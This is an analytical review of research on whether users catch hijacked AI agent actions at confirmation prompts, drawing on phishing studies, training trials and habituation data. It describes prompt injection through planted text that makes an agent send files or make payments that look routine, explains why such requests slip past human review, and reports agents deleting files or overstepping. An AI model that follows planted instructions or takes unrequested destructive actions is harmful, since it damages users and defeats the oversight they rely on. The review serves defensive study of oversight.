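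Phishing messages generated by language models contain fewer obvious spelling and grammar errors and are harder to tell from routine content by conventional features, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of such phishing. The review also cites studies in which messages that relied on scarcity, such as a limited offer, were easier to recognize, and adding an appeal to authority made detection less accurate.

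### What an agent's user is missing

If people recognize phishing by signs that an agent's request doesn't have, phishing research would overestimate how well they detect hijacked actions. The most obvious such sign is the sender. In the emails Winokur and colleagues used, 73.9% of the phishing came from an external sender, compared with 18.2% of the legitimate mail. Someone who flagged every external email would have caught almost exactly as much phishing as the participants did, though with more false alarms.

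Urgent language was nearly as useful, appearing in 62.3% of the phishing emails and 10.4% of the legitimate ones. A simple statistical model given only which of six such cues each email contained classified 77.4% of the emails correctly, compared with 82.1% for people. The participants may have used other cues too, and their training covered mismatches between the sender and the rest of the email, not external senders in general. But they could have achieved much of their sensitivity by using a few surface features.

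*Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), a study of how people process email, found that paying attention to the sender can make them less susceptible to phishing. This doesn't help users with confirmation prompts, because the agent sends every request, hijacked or not. The agent also has no particular reason to sound urgent. In a local violation, however, an unfamiliar recipient can be as much of a warning as an external sender in an email.

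The agent also has better information than most phishers. Francia and colleagues' participants became suspicious when an email got details of their work wrong, and outsiders will often make such mistakes. An attacker who plants text in a vendor's note doesn't need to know the auditor's name or how the user labels files, because the agent can fill in these details from the user's documents. The resulting request may contain no errors, even if the planted text was generic.

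Such a request would probably rate as very difficult to detect on the Phish Scale. In the invoice example, sending a file to the auditor is a normal workplace process and relevant to the user's job, and refusing would leave the work unfinished. A one-line prompt also has little room for cues that would give it away. NIST designed the scale for emails, so this is only an analogy, but a phishing email is unlikely to fit its recipient's situation as closely as a request that completes a task the recipient assigned.

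Users' state of mind may also differ. According to *Are You Sure?*, people are naturally wary of an unsolicited email but inclined to trust an agent they have chosen to give a task. Their main question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The attacker also reaches them indirectly, by deceiving the agent, which then passes the deception on as a trusted insider.

This argument is plausible, but *Are You Sure?* didn't test it, because no participants received ordinary phishing for comparison. The contrast is also limited, because people assign work to colleagues too, and phishing that imitates a colleague already benefits from that trust. In the study by Francia and colleagues, emails from a named person who mentioned a real coworker were more convincing than emails from a department. Such emails are probably the closest phishing gets to a request from a hijacked agent.

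Finally, people can avoid phishing by ignoring the email, and most of those who avoid a simulated attack may have done little more than that. But ignoring a confirmation prompt immediately holds up the task, because the agent can't continue until the user answers.

Approving a hijacked action can also do damage faster than clicking a phishing link. After clicking, the victim often still has to enter a password on another page and may become suspicious there. An agent that has permission to send a file can send it without any further action from the user.

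### What an agent's user has instead

Users of agents know what they asked for, which is a large advantage. Participants in phishing experiments often have to judge someone else's mail. In *Email fraud*, for example, they saw 18 phishing and 18 legitimate emails and had to treat each one as relevant to the recipient, so they couldn't dismiss a fake delivery notice on the grounds that they hadn't ordered anything. Winokur and colleagues' participants couldn't know whether Nebulon was really changing its payroll system.

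When an agent proposes an action unrelated to the task, the user can refuse it without looking for signs of phishing. Users could therefore recognize such actions more accurately than people recognize phishing in laboratory studies.

This advantage shrinks when the action resembles a step the user expects, like the email to the auditor. Similarly, knowing about a shared project makes a phishing email from a supposed colleague seem more legitimate.

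The timing of the prompt may also help. A phishing email competes for attention with the rest of the inbox, whereas a confirmation prompt stops the agent so that the user can decide on one action. This should reduce the number of users who act without looking at all, but by how much is less clear, because the bank customers who typed in their confirmation codes without checking the transfer also had a decision to make.

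The third advantage is that the software can control how the request appears. A phisher writes the whole email, including the parts meant to reassure the reader, but an agent's software can take the actual recipient, amount and file name from the proposed action and show them in the same place every time, however the agent describes them. The user can then check a specific detail instead of judging whether the message feels right overall.

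Specific information seems to help people recognize phishing. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, an online experiment with 489 participants, advice based on the particular email worked better than generic advice. But such advice explains what the details of an email mean, and most confirmation prompts show the details of an action without explaining them.

### Which findings apply to agents

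These differences push in opposite directions, so neither the 75% nor the 21% is an estimate for agents. The 21% is less useful because it depends on how many people read their email, and a confirmation prompt that blocks the agent has no equivalent of an unread message.

The 75% figure is more useful for local violations that a prompt displays clearly. As in the laboratory, the user looks at a single request that contains enough evidence to reject it. Unlike the laboratory participants, the user knows the task, but usually isn't looking for attacks and hasn't just had training. The first difference should raise accuracy and the other two should lower it, so 75% is a reasonable starting point for a fairly attentive user and optimistic for a busy one.

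The effect of fit carries over to confirmation prompts better than any particular rate does. People relax when a message matches what they expect, whether or not it is an email. A hijacked action that imitates the next step of the user's task should therefore be harder to catch than one that doesn't. Fit roughly doubled the odds of intending to click. If it also doubled the odds of missing an attack, a detection rate of 75% would fall to about 60%. This calculation only illustrates the size of the effect, and it assumes that the user can still see something wrong.

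The findings about confidence probably apply to confirmation prompts too. They don't depend on a suspicious sender, and studies outside email found similar results. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were confident about most of the coding errors they missed, and Qin and Duan's participants were about equally confident in their decisions on dangerous and harmless wallet requests. A user's confidence in approving an action is only weak evidence that the action is safe.

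For cumulative violations, phishing accuracy is the wrong benchmark unless the confirmation prompt shows the history or the contents of the file. Winokur and colleagues removed emails whose sender and link looked legitimate enough to contradict their phishing label, so that a careful reader had a fair chance of judging each remaining email correctly. A prompt that shows only "send report.csv to the auditor" resembles the emails they removed, because it doesn't give the user enough information to recognize the violation.

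## Does training help?

Phishing training, as companies usually run it, has little effect on how often employees click phishing links. In three large field trials, click rates for trained and untrained employees differed by less than two percentage points, and in two of the trials the trained employees clicked slightly more. Training looks much more effective in laboratory studies, where people often take a test soon after the lesson.

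Although these trials involve email rather than agents, they test an obvious remedy for low detection rates, which is to show people simulated attacks and explain what they missed.

### Three field trials

Two of the trials tested embedded training, in which a company sends its employees simulated phishing emails. Only the employees who fall for a given email land on the training page, which explains the test and how to recognize such emails.

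*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the eight-month hospital trial in which 56% of staff clicked at least once. UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. After a click, four of the groups saw a training page. The page had either fixed text or a question-and-answer exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email the person had just clicked on. The control group saw an ordinary error page.

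Training probably reduced clicking in the trial, but only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the training groups, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points, or about 13% in relative terms. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between emails, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%).

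The 1.7-point average understates the training page's effect on people who saw it, because employees who had never clicked had never seen a page and so had the same experience as the control group. About 10% of employees had clicked after the first month, and more than half had by the end. If a third of the people who received a typical email had already seen a training page, and the page affected only them, the 1.7 points would amount to a drop of about five points in that group. That would be a useful reduction, although click rates differed by almost 30 points between the least and most effective emails.

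*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. A partner company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous after clicking, such as entering a password, and the other half did not. The trained half clicked on 3,593 emails and the untrained half on 3,087, or about 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails they received. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, at 2,730 compared with 2,155, which is a difference of only one percentage point but a relative increase of 27%.

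Lain and colleagues suggest that the training page may have given employees a false sense of security about the company's IT. Employees who make a mistake and see only a harmless page could easily get the impression that mistakes are safe. However, the trial doesn't establish this explanation, and Lain and colleagues limit their conclusion to this way of delivering voluntary training.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training at a US financial technology company. One group of 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, and another 6,026 also did interactive exercises. A control group of 462 had no training until after the test. Each person then received one simulated phishing email within three months of the training period.

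| | Employees | Length of trial | Clicked, untrained | Clicked, trained | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 months | 13.8% | 12.0% | −1.7 | −13% |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 15 months | 5.2% | 6.1% | +0.9 | +16% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 5 months | 9.8% | 10.5% | +0.7 | +7% |

The title of Rozema and Davis's paper is more definite than their data justify. The control group had only 462 people, about 45 of whom clicked, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of training on the click rate runs from a reduction of two percentage points to an increase of three and a half. Training could have worked as well as it did in San Diego, but this trial was probably too small to detect it.

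### Training against the hardest emails

An average over all emails could also hide a benefit for the hardest ones. Rozema and Davis found some sign of this. Relative to its effect on easy emails, training lowered the click rate on hard ones by 9.7 points for the lecture group and 9.1 points for the group with exercises.

These numbers compare training's effect on hard emails with its effect on easy ones. Training seemed to increase clicks on easy emails, so the numbers probably overstate the reduction on hard ones. If training added four points for easy emails, for example, a relative change of −9.7 would mean a reduction of 5.7 points for hard ones. The comparison also depends on very few people. If the company spread the emails evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard one. Rozema and Davis treat the overall pattern as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014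 is below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The result deserves a larger test because a hijacked action that looks routine resembles a hard phishing email. But the San Diego trial gives little reason for optimism. Its most successful email, about vacation policy, fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each training group. Training helped much more with an email that few people fell for even without it. That email, about a compromised login account, fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1% of each training group.

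### Seconds on the training page

Most employees in the San Diego study barely looked at the training. Depending on the type of page, between 37% and 51% of visits were recorded as lasting zero seconds, although tracking blockers could account for some of these. More than half of all visits ended within ten seconds, and more than three quarters within a minute. Employees completed the training in only 24% of visits.

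People completed 23% of the sessions when they saw a training page for the first time and 24% when they had seen one before, so fatigue doesn't seem to explain the low completion rate. Ho and colleagues think employees treat security as secondary to their work. Users who answer an agent's confirmation prompt in the middle of a task probably have the same priorities.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024), a later field study, concluded that if people don't read the training page, any benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the material, because they lacked time or didn't find it useful, and enforcing the training didn't help. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the same research, training slightly reduced later failures, but so did an email that only warned employees of consequences if they failed again.

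This makes phishing look more like a problem of attention than of knowledge. People know that a link can be dangerous, but they aren't thinking about it when they click. A better explanation of suspicious links would do little for them, while a reminder at the right moment might. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, a warning at the top of the simulated phishing emails reduced clicks by about two thirds, which is far more than any of the training achieved. (The warning appeared on every phishing email in those groups, which no real filter could manage.)

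### Better results in other studies

The evidence for training comes mainly from studies in which people learned and were tested under controlled conditions. In their review of this research, Ho and colleagues report that after training, people score higher on security quizzes and are better at picking phishing emails out of a set. In role-playing experiments with embedded training, people remembered what they had learned for at least several days, and repeated rounds helped.

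Some of the favorable evidence comes from real email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a paper on simulated phishing, summarizes a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues that compared two kinds of training. One taught rules for recognizing phishing, and the other used mindfulness techniques to encourage people to pause and think about what a message requests. Ten days later, the researchers sent a simulated phishing email requesting university login details. People with mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than people who had learned rules or had no training.

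The summary of *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) doesn't give the effect size, and ten days is a short follow-up. But the finding fits the idea that attention is the problem. This kind of training may also suit agents better than a list of warning signs, because a hijacked request often has none, whereas users can sensibly ask "Does this step belong to what I asked for?" about any request.

Training may also lead people to report phishing, which helps colleagues who haven't opened the email yet. In their 2025 poster *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis wrote that interactive training increased reporting by 37% compared with the control group. The abstract gives a sample of about 4,000 people at a US financial technology company, so this was probably an earlier stage of their larger trial. In the final results for 12,511 people, 9.9% of the interactive group and 8.9% of the control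 group reported the email. The relative increase was then only 11%, and chance could easily explain it.

### Why the results disagree

People who take a quiz or judge a set of test emails know that some of the messages are malicious. Someone who learns to examine links will do better on such a test, but at work that person must also remember to examine them. Training can therefore increase knowledge while barely changing behavior. Laboratory volunteers also spend much longer on the training material than employees do, about 15 minutes in one study that Ho and colleagues cite.

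The benefit also fades. Studies in the same review found that people's scores improved right after training but were back to their original level after four or five months. Another study found that the improvement from a single session was gone after one month. People will therefore do better on a test on the day of training than with an email that arrives weeks later.

Fading could explain some of the weak field results, but probably not all of them. Every employee at UC San Diego Health also has to take a general security course once a year. If its benefit lasted even a few months, employees who had just taken it should have clicked less than those who had taken it long ago. Ho and colleagues found no such relationship. Employees who had finished the course within the past month did about as well as those who had finished it more than a year earlier, so either the benefit disappears within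 weeks or there was hardly any to begin with.

Studies without a control group have a more serious problem, because click rates can fall without anyone learning anything. If a company started the year with the vacation email from San Diego, which 30.8% of recipients clicked on, and ended it with the one about a suspended Outlook account, which 1.8% clicked on, its click rate could fall by 94% even if the training had no effect. Ho and colleagues raise this concern about earlier studies that found improvement over time but had no true control group.

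Companies that sell training have an interest in showing a steep decline in click rates. A vendor that supplies both the lessons and the test emails can also influence how hard the test is. Rozema and Davis point out that a company aiming for a click rate of around 2% can get there by sending easy emails. This doesn't mean that vendors manipulate their figures, but a falling click rate is weak evidence that training works unless it is compared with the rate among similar untrained people who received the same emails.

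### The people who finish

The most encouraging result from San Diego was that employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who had the same kind of exercise available but didn't complete one. However, people who finish optional security training are probably more careful anyway.

Ho and colleagues answer that this should also apply to people who finished a fixed page, yet those people did no better than the ones who left early. In fact, each additional fixed page that someone completed went along with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. (People can only complete several pages if they have failed several tests, which may explain at least part of this.)

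That reply is weakened by a difference in what the two kinds of training required. Employees could finish a fixed page by scrolling to a button at the bottom, but they had to answer every question to finish the interactive exercise. They completed between 24% and 33% of the fixed pages, but only between 16% and 24% of the exercises. Those who finished an exercise may therefore have been unusually conscientious.

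Comparing everyone assigned to each type of training avoids this problem because the assignment was random. Averaged over the ten emails, the click rate was 12.1% in the groups with fixed pages and 12.0% in the groups with exercises. Exercises might still help, since so few people finished one that even a real benefit would barely change the average. But this result does mean that the 19% can't be used to estimate what would happen if a company made everyone finish. Ho and colleagues also leave that question open.

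### Does an encounter with a hijacked agent teach caution?

*Are You Sure?* recommends a "security flight simulator" in which people encounter compromised agents safely and learn from their mistakes. It concludes that personal experience "changes behavior in a way that abstract warnings cannot." The evidence is participants' answers to a question at the end of the study: "Will you be more cautious when using agentic systems in the future?" Among those who had noticed an attack under one of the two stronger warnings, over 90% answered yes.

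The study didn't measure later behavior, so it can't show whether participants became more careful. They answered yes, no or unsure at the end, after the questionnaires had described the attacks to them. Most people would say yes at that point, and doing so takes little effort. The employees who left the training page after a few seconds might also have promised to be more careful.

The 90% also covers only participants who had noticed something, so it leaves out the people who most need training. The published figures imply that only about 40 to 70 participants noticed something under the stronger warnings. The paper's introduction instead attributes the result to "deceived users", which suggests people who had missed the attack, but the trust those people had in agents often rose.

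The study also had no comparison group. To find out whether experience teaches more than an abstract warning, the researchers would have had to give other participants only the warning and then test both groups. Each participant did three tasks with a fault in each, so if encountering attacks made people better at noticing them, they should have noticed more in the third task than in the first, but the paper doesn't report results by task order.

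A participant who became more cautious after training might not have become better at recognizing attacks. With the conventional prompt in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 45% of hijacked requests and 8% of legitimate ones. Suppose they became cautious enough to refuse 20% of legitimate requests, with no improvement in their ability to tell the two apart. They would then refuse about 66% of hijacked requests. That might be worthwhile for payments, but users would refuse more than twice as many legitimate requests as before, and many would presumably go back to their old habits.

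Like a flight simulator, embedded phishing training lets people make mistakes in a realistic setting without harm, then immediately explains them. It reduced clicks slightly in one field trial and increased them in another. A simulator for reviewing agent actions could hold people's attention longer than a web page does, but the phishing trials are a good reason not to assume it would work.

### Reasons why agents could be different

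Training about agents might help more than another phishing lesson because many users have more to learn about agents. Office workers have heard about phishing for years. In the San Diego trial, even the control group of hospital staff took an annual course, and the company in the trial by Lain and colleagues was already running an awareness campaign. Both trials therefore measured what extra training adds for people who know the basics.

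Prompt injection is less familiar than phishing, and few participants in *Are You Sure?* could correctly describe it. Users who don't know that an agent may follow instructions in a vendor's note have little reason to be suspicious of what the agent does after reading it. Explaining the attack to them for the first time could therefore help more than another reminder about phishing links.

Training could also teach users to look beyond the prompt, for example by opening report.csv before approving the transfer or comparing an account number with the original invoice. These habits give users new evidence rather than just making them warier, and without such evidence no lesson will help them distinguish two requests that look identical on the screen. Users might not keep checking after several weeks of harmless files.

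The experiments on agent approval don't show how much training would help. All the reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues had the same two practice rounds, and Yan's participants differed in how they approved actions, not in their training. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues is more relevant, since its participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier work had done. But those defects were ordinary programming errors, and everyone got the feedback, so there was no comparison group. The study also measured only the next three tasks, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last or carry over to everyday work.

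### A trial that would answer the question

A company whose employees already use agents could run the necessary trial. It would assign people at random to one of four groups:

- no training
- a short explanation of prompt injection
- practice with simulated hijacks, followed by an explanation of each one
- a brief reminder that agents can be hijacked

Lain and Jost's findings make the reminder group important. If that group did as well as the practice group, the company could spare everyone the longer lesson.

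In the following months, the agent's software would occasionally insert a simulated hijacked request into ordinary work and block the action if the user approved it. Employees would know about the tests but not when to expect them. Some requests would contain a visible error, such as a wrong recipient, and others would be wrong only because of earlier steps. Users would always need access to the evidence for a correct decision, either in the prompt or in a file they could open. Testing after a day, a month and five months would show how quickly any benefit fades.

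The researchers would also record how often people refuse the agent's legitimate requests. Phishing trials usually lack this figure, but agents make legitimate requests all day, so this trial could measure it. The results could show whether training made people better at recognizing attacks or just more likely to refuse any request. The analysis would have to include everyone assigned to a group, even those who skipped the lesson.

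Some simulated attacks would themselves cause problems. The company in the trial by Lain and colleagues canceled a planned email that imitated a fraudulent message from the chief executive, because it had caused confusion. A simulated request to pay a supplier could lead to worried phone calls even if no money moved.

The trial would also have to be large. If each person saw one hijacked request and training raised the detection rate from 45% to 55%, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual significance level. An improvement of two percentage points, closer to what phishing training achieved in San Diego, would require almost 10,000 people per group. Testing each person several times would reduce these numbers, but employees tested too often would learn to expect the tests.

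## What do repeated prompts do to attention?

People pay less attention to a prompt the more often they have seen it, and a coding agent can show its user dozens of prompts a day. In an experiment by Anthropic, testers refused about 17% of clearly dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is much weaker evidence of inattention.

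### Habituation and how researchers measure it

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence. People who move next to a railway line, for example, soon stop noticing the trains. Habituation differs from tiredness, which weakens responses to everything, because a habituated person responds again when the stimulus changes. Researchers can therefore test for habituation by changing a warning's appearance after many repetitions and checking whether attention recovers.

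A user may also stop reading prompts for the sensible reason that they have learned the agent's requests are nearly always fine. Habituation, tiredness and learned trust all look the same in a log because each produces a quick approval.

Eye tracking and brain imaging measure attention directly, but they don't show whether the person would have refused a bad request. Response times and refusal rates are easier to collect from a working product. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for documenting how agents behave, lists both as evidence of whether human approval is real or a formality. It also proposes "habituation testing", in which the software mixes deliberately wrong proposals in with the real ones and blocks the wrong ones from taking effect if a reviewer approves them. Of these measures, only habituation testing shows how often reviewers catch wrong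 proposals.

### Earlier research on security warnings

In a 2010 field experiment on consent dialogs, Böhme and Köpsell found that people agreed more readily the more the dialog looked like a software license agreement. A habit formed on one kind of dialog can evidently carry over to another. This matters for AI agents because a confirmation prompt can use the same frame and question for a harmless test command as for a transfer of private data.

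Felt and colleagues studied the permission lists that Android phones showed in 2012 when someone installed an app. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the Android research as finding that users paid limited attention to permissions and had a limited understanding of them. The two problems probably reinforce each other, since people have little reason to keep reading a list they don't understand.

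Anderson, Vance and colleagues used brain imaging in a 2015 study to measure habituation to warnings. The brain's response to a warning weakened with repetition, but less so when the warning's appearance changed. They later found that attention to warnings declined over a working week but partly recovered between days. In their field experiment lasting several weeks, phone users heeded permission warnings less and less.

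People do pay attention to some warnings. When Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to real browser warnings in 2013, most users heeded the ones about malware and phishing. Those warnings fill the whole window, appear rarely, and usually mean that something is wrong. An agent's confirmation prompt is more like the license agreement, because it appears often and usually when there is no problem.

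### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tester study in more detail than scalex.dev's one-line summary. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the command had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

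The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Players of the scalex.dev game refused about 88% of obviously destructive commands. Anthropic doesn't list its commands, so they may have been harder to recognize, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of almost 75 percentage points. The players were looking for threats, while the testers were trying to get through a coding task. In *Are You Sure?*, people who were also busy with a task noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time, which is much closer to the testers' result.

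The testers were probably less careful than ordinary users because they worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, and it published the result to justify making automatic review the default in its own product. Still, the sample is large, and the testers didn't know what the researchers were looking for, which is rare in this field.

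The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop compares different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, and so would have missed more from the beginning. The later commands don't seem to have been harder to recognize, because Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked the same share of planted commands throughout.

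Even if habituation caused the entire 12-percentage-point drop, testers were already approving 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. They may have learned to approve prompts from years of other dialogs, or they may never have thought it was their job to judge the commands.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

The 97% comes from real use of Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported a 93% approval rate and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that such a high rate suggests many users are approving reflexively.

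Many probably are, but the approval rate can't establish it. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 prompts, five of which they should refuse:

| | Bad requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive user | 5 of 5 | 25 of 995 | 97% | 100% |
| Inattentive user | 0 of 5 | 30 of 995 | 97% | 0% |

Both have the approval rate that Anthropic reports. A user who made no mistakes at all would have a higher one, 99.5%.

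The 97% does reveal something about false refusals. If nearly all prompts are legitimate, users can't be refusing many more than 3% of the legitimate ones. Reviewers with the conventional prompt in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues refused 8.3%, so real users seem readier to approve. With the same sensitivity as those reviewers, a false refusal rate of 3% would mean a detection rate of about 27% instead of 45%. (This is only an illustration, because the two groups saw different requests.)

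The increase from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful between March and August, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the more cautious users may have switched to automatic review. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. So the same people who approve almost every command evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. But the difference doesn't measure attention alone. A plan is easier to judge than a command, and people often have their own opinion about how to do the work. They may also receive many more disappointing plans than dangerous commands.

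*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This suggests that many developers mainly check whether the agent is still on task, which gives them no reason to stop a hijacked action that looks like the next step.

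Anthropic also examined harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as damage to a production system, compared with 2.4% of those under automatic review. But users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for different work, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the task.

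### When users stop answering prompts

Users who are tired of prompts can turn many of them off, and many users do. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python to run anything, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

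Nobody can refuse an action at a prompt that never appears. The share of hijacked actions that a user stops in practice is therefore

share stopped = share that trigger a prompt × detection rate at the prompt

Suppose hijacked actions were spread evenly over all sessions, and a quarter of those sessions had no prompts. If users detected 45% of the hijacked actions they were prompted about, they would stop about 34% of all hijacked actions. Broad rules in the remaining sessions would lower this further.

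Experienced users rely more on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked users who signed up after September 19, 2025. The rate at which they let Claude run without any manual approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Reaching 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February required about five a day, so the most experienced group consists of unusually heavy users, who may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

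Habituation is only one possible reason for the increase. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn the product. Anthropic makes this point in the study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Experienced users also keep supervising the agent. According to the jc-aiwiki summary, they interrupt it more often, with the rate rising from 5% after about ten sessions to around 9%. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with it. They corrected the agent even more often after it had finished a turn.

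So users may shift some of their attention from prompts to watching the agent work. This is a reasonable way to catch misunderstandings, which usually become obvious as the work goes on, when the user can still correct them. It offers less protection against a hijacked action that takes one step, such as sending a file, because the file has already been sent by the time the user interrupts.

Some standing approvals have also become public. Claude Code saves "don't ask again" answers in a settings file, and the security firm Apiiro found 104,185 copies of that file on the code-sharing site GitHub, as reported in iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Some of the saved approvals included the exact command, along with any password typed into it, and 1,122 of the files contained at least one real secret. By trying to avoid prompts, these users had unknowingly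 created a new security problem. The file count doesn't show what share of users give standing approvals, since most copies presumably never leave the developer's computer.

### Reports of damaged files

The collection of public reports by Zhong and colleagues shows what can happen after people stop reviewing. They analyzed 290 reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. User review was among the causes in 105:

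| Problem with user review | Reports |
|---|---|
| Actions ran on automatic approval | 80 |
| The prompt was uninformative | 31 |
| Either or both | 105 |

The two kinds of failure have different explanations. In the 80 reports, users had turned the prompts off or let the agent proceed without them. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The 31 uninformative prompts, like the one for `cargo build`, didn't make clear what the user was approving.

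One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its protection against deleting files so that the agent could clean up duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user's decision was sensible for the cleanup, but the agent could still delete files after that task was done.

The 105 reports make up 36% of the collection, but poor review's share of all damage by agents could be different, because people chose to publish these cases and nobody knows how many harmful actions users refused without reporting them. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. Most reports also had several causes. The agent's software was a cause in 218 and the model in 168. Only 21 involved prompt injection, so the collection is mainly about agents' own mistakes.

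### What developers report about themselves

Surveys can only show whether people believe they review requests carefully. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for access to the internet and other outside services, at 36%.

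Developers who were careful with code were not much more careful with actions:

| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed code less carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no such knowledge | 20 of 46 (43%) |

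The difference between 61% and 67% could easily be chance. A conscientious person can evidently review one part of an agent's work thoroughly and another quickly. Developers can revisit code later, but a prompt interrupts their work and then disappears. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes did report reviewing four types of action more closely, including destructive commands, but few other review habits made a difference.

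The last two rows are more surprising, because people who knew about incidents reported approving without close review more often. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. The survey can't establish which came first, and some developers may have become aware of the danger through something they had approved.

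These answers are self-reported. Approving a low-risk action without looking closely can be reasonable, so Wu and colleagues treat this as a habit, not a mistake. They kept 203 of 583 responses after discarding suspicious ones, which made the sample cleaner, but it is not representative of developers in general.

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about changes over time. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Participants could choose several answers:

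| Self-reported behavior | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

A third of the practitioners had noticed themselves becoming less careful, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. Habituation is hard to observe in oneself, since people may not realize they have stopped noticing prompts. The 47.7% figure may also depend on who answers and how researchers ask, since the share was only three in 16 in *Options, Not Clicks*.

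Participants also explained why they skip requests. One said that constant prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said it was exhausting to read each request and then decide. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and used shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

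These shortcuts let people save their attention for requests that stand out. If people behave as they told Salerno and colleagues they do, even someone who skims everything else will look closely at a request to delete a system folder. A hijacked action that looks routine gets the least attention because it is neither unexpected nor obviously destructive.

### What nobody has measured yet

No study appears to have followed the same people through weeks of real agent prompts with hijacked actions planted among them. The approval experiments are far too short. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues made 12 decisions each, those in Yan's study supervised a single simulated day, and Anthropic's testers worked through one session.

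Research that depends on habituation has had to assume how fast it sets in. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes a simulation in which every prompt during a ten-task session makes the next approval more likely. Changing the assumed strength of that effect changes which approval policy performs best. Wu and colleagues leave to future studies the hypothesis that developers review less closely as requests accumulate in a session.

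Companies already have some of the data needed to estimate a detection rate. Anthropic collected a small set of real cases in which its agent overstepped, partly from sessions where an employee had refused the action. These cases show that people sometimes catch a bad request during ordinary work, but nobody can calculate the rate without knowing how many similar requests employees approved. Planting bad requests would solve this problem, because researchers could count how many were approved.

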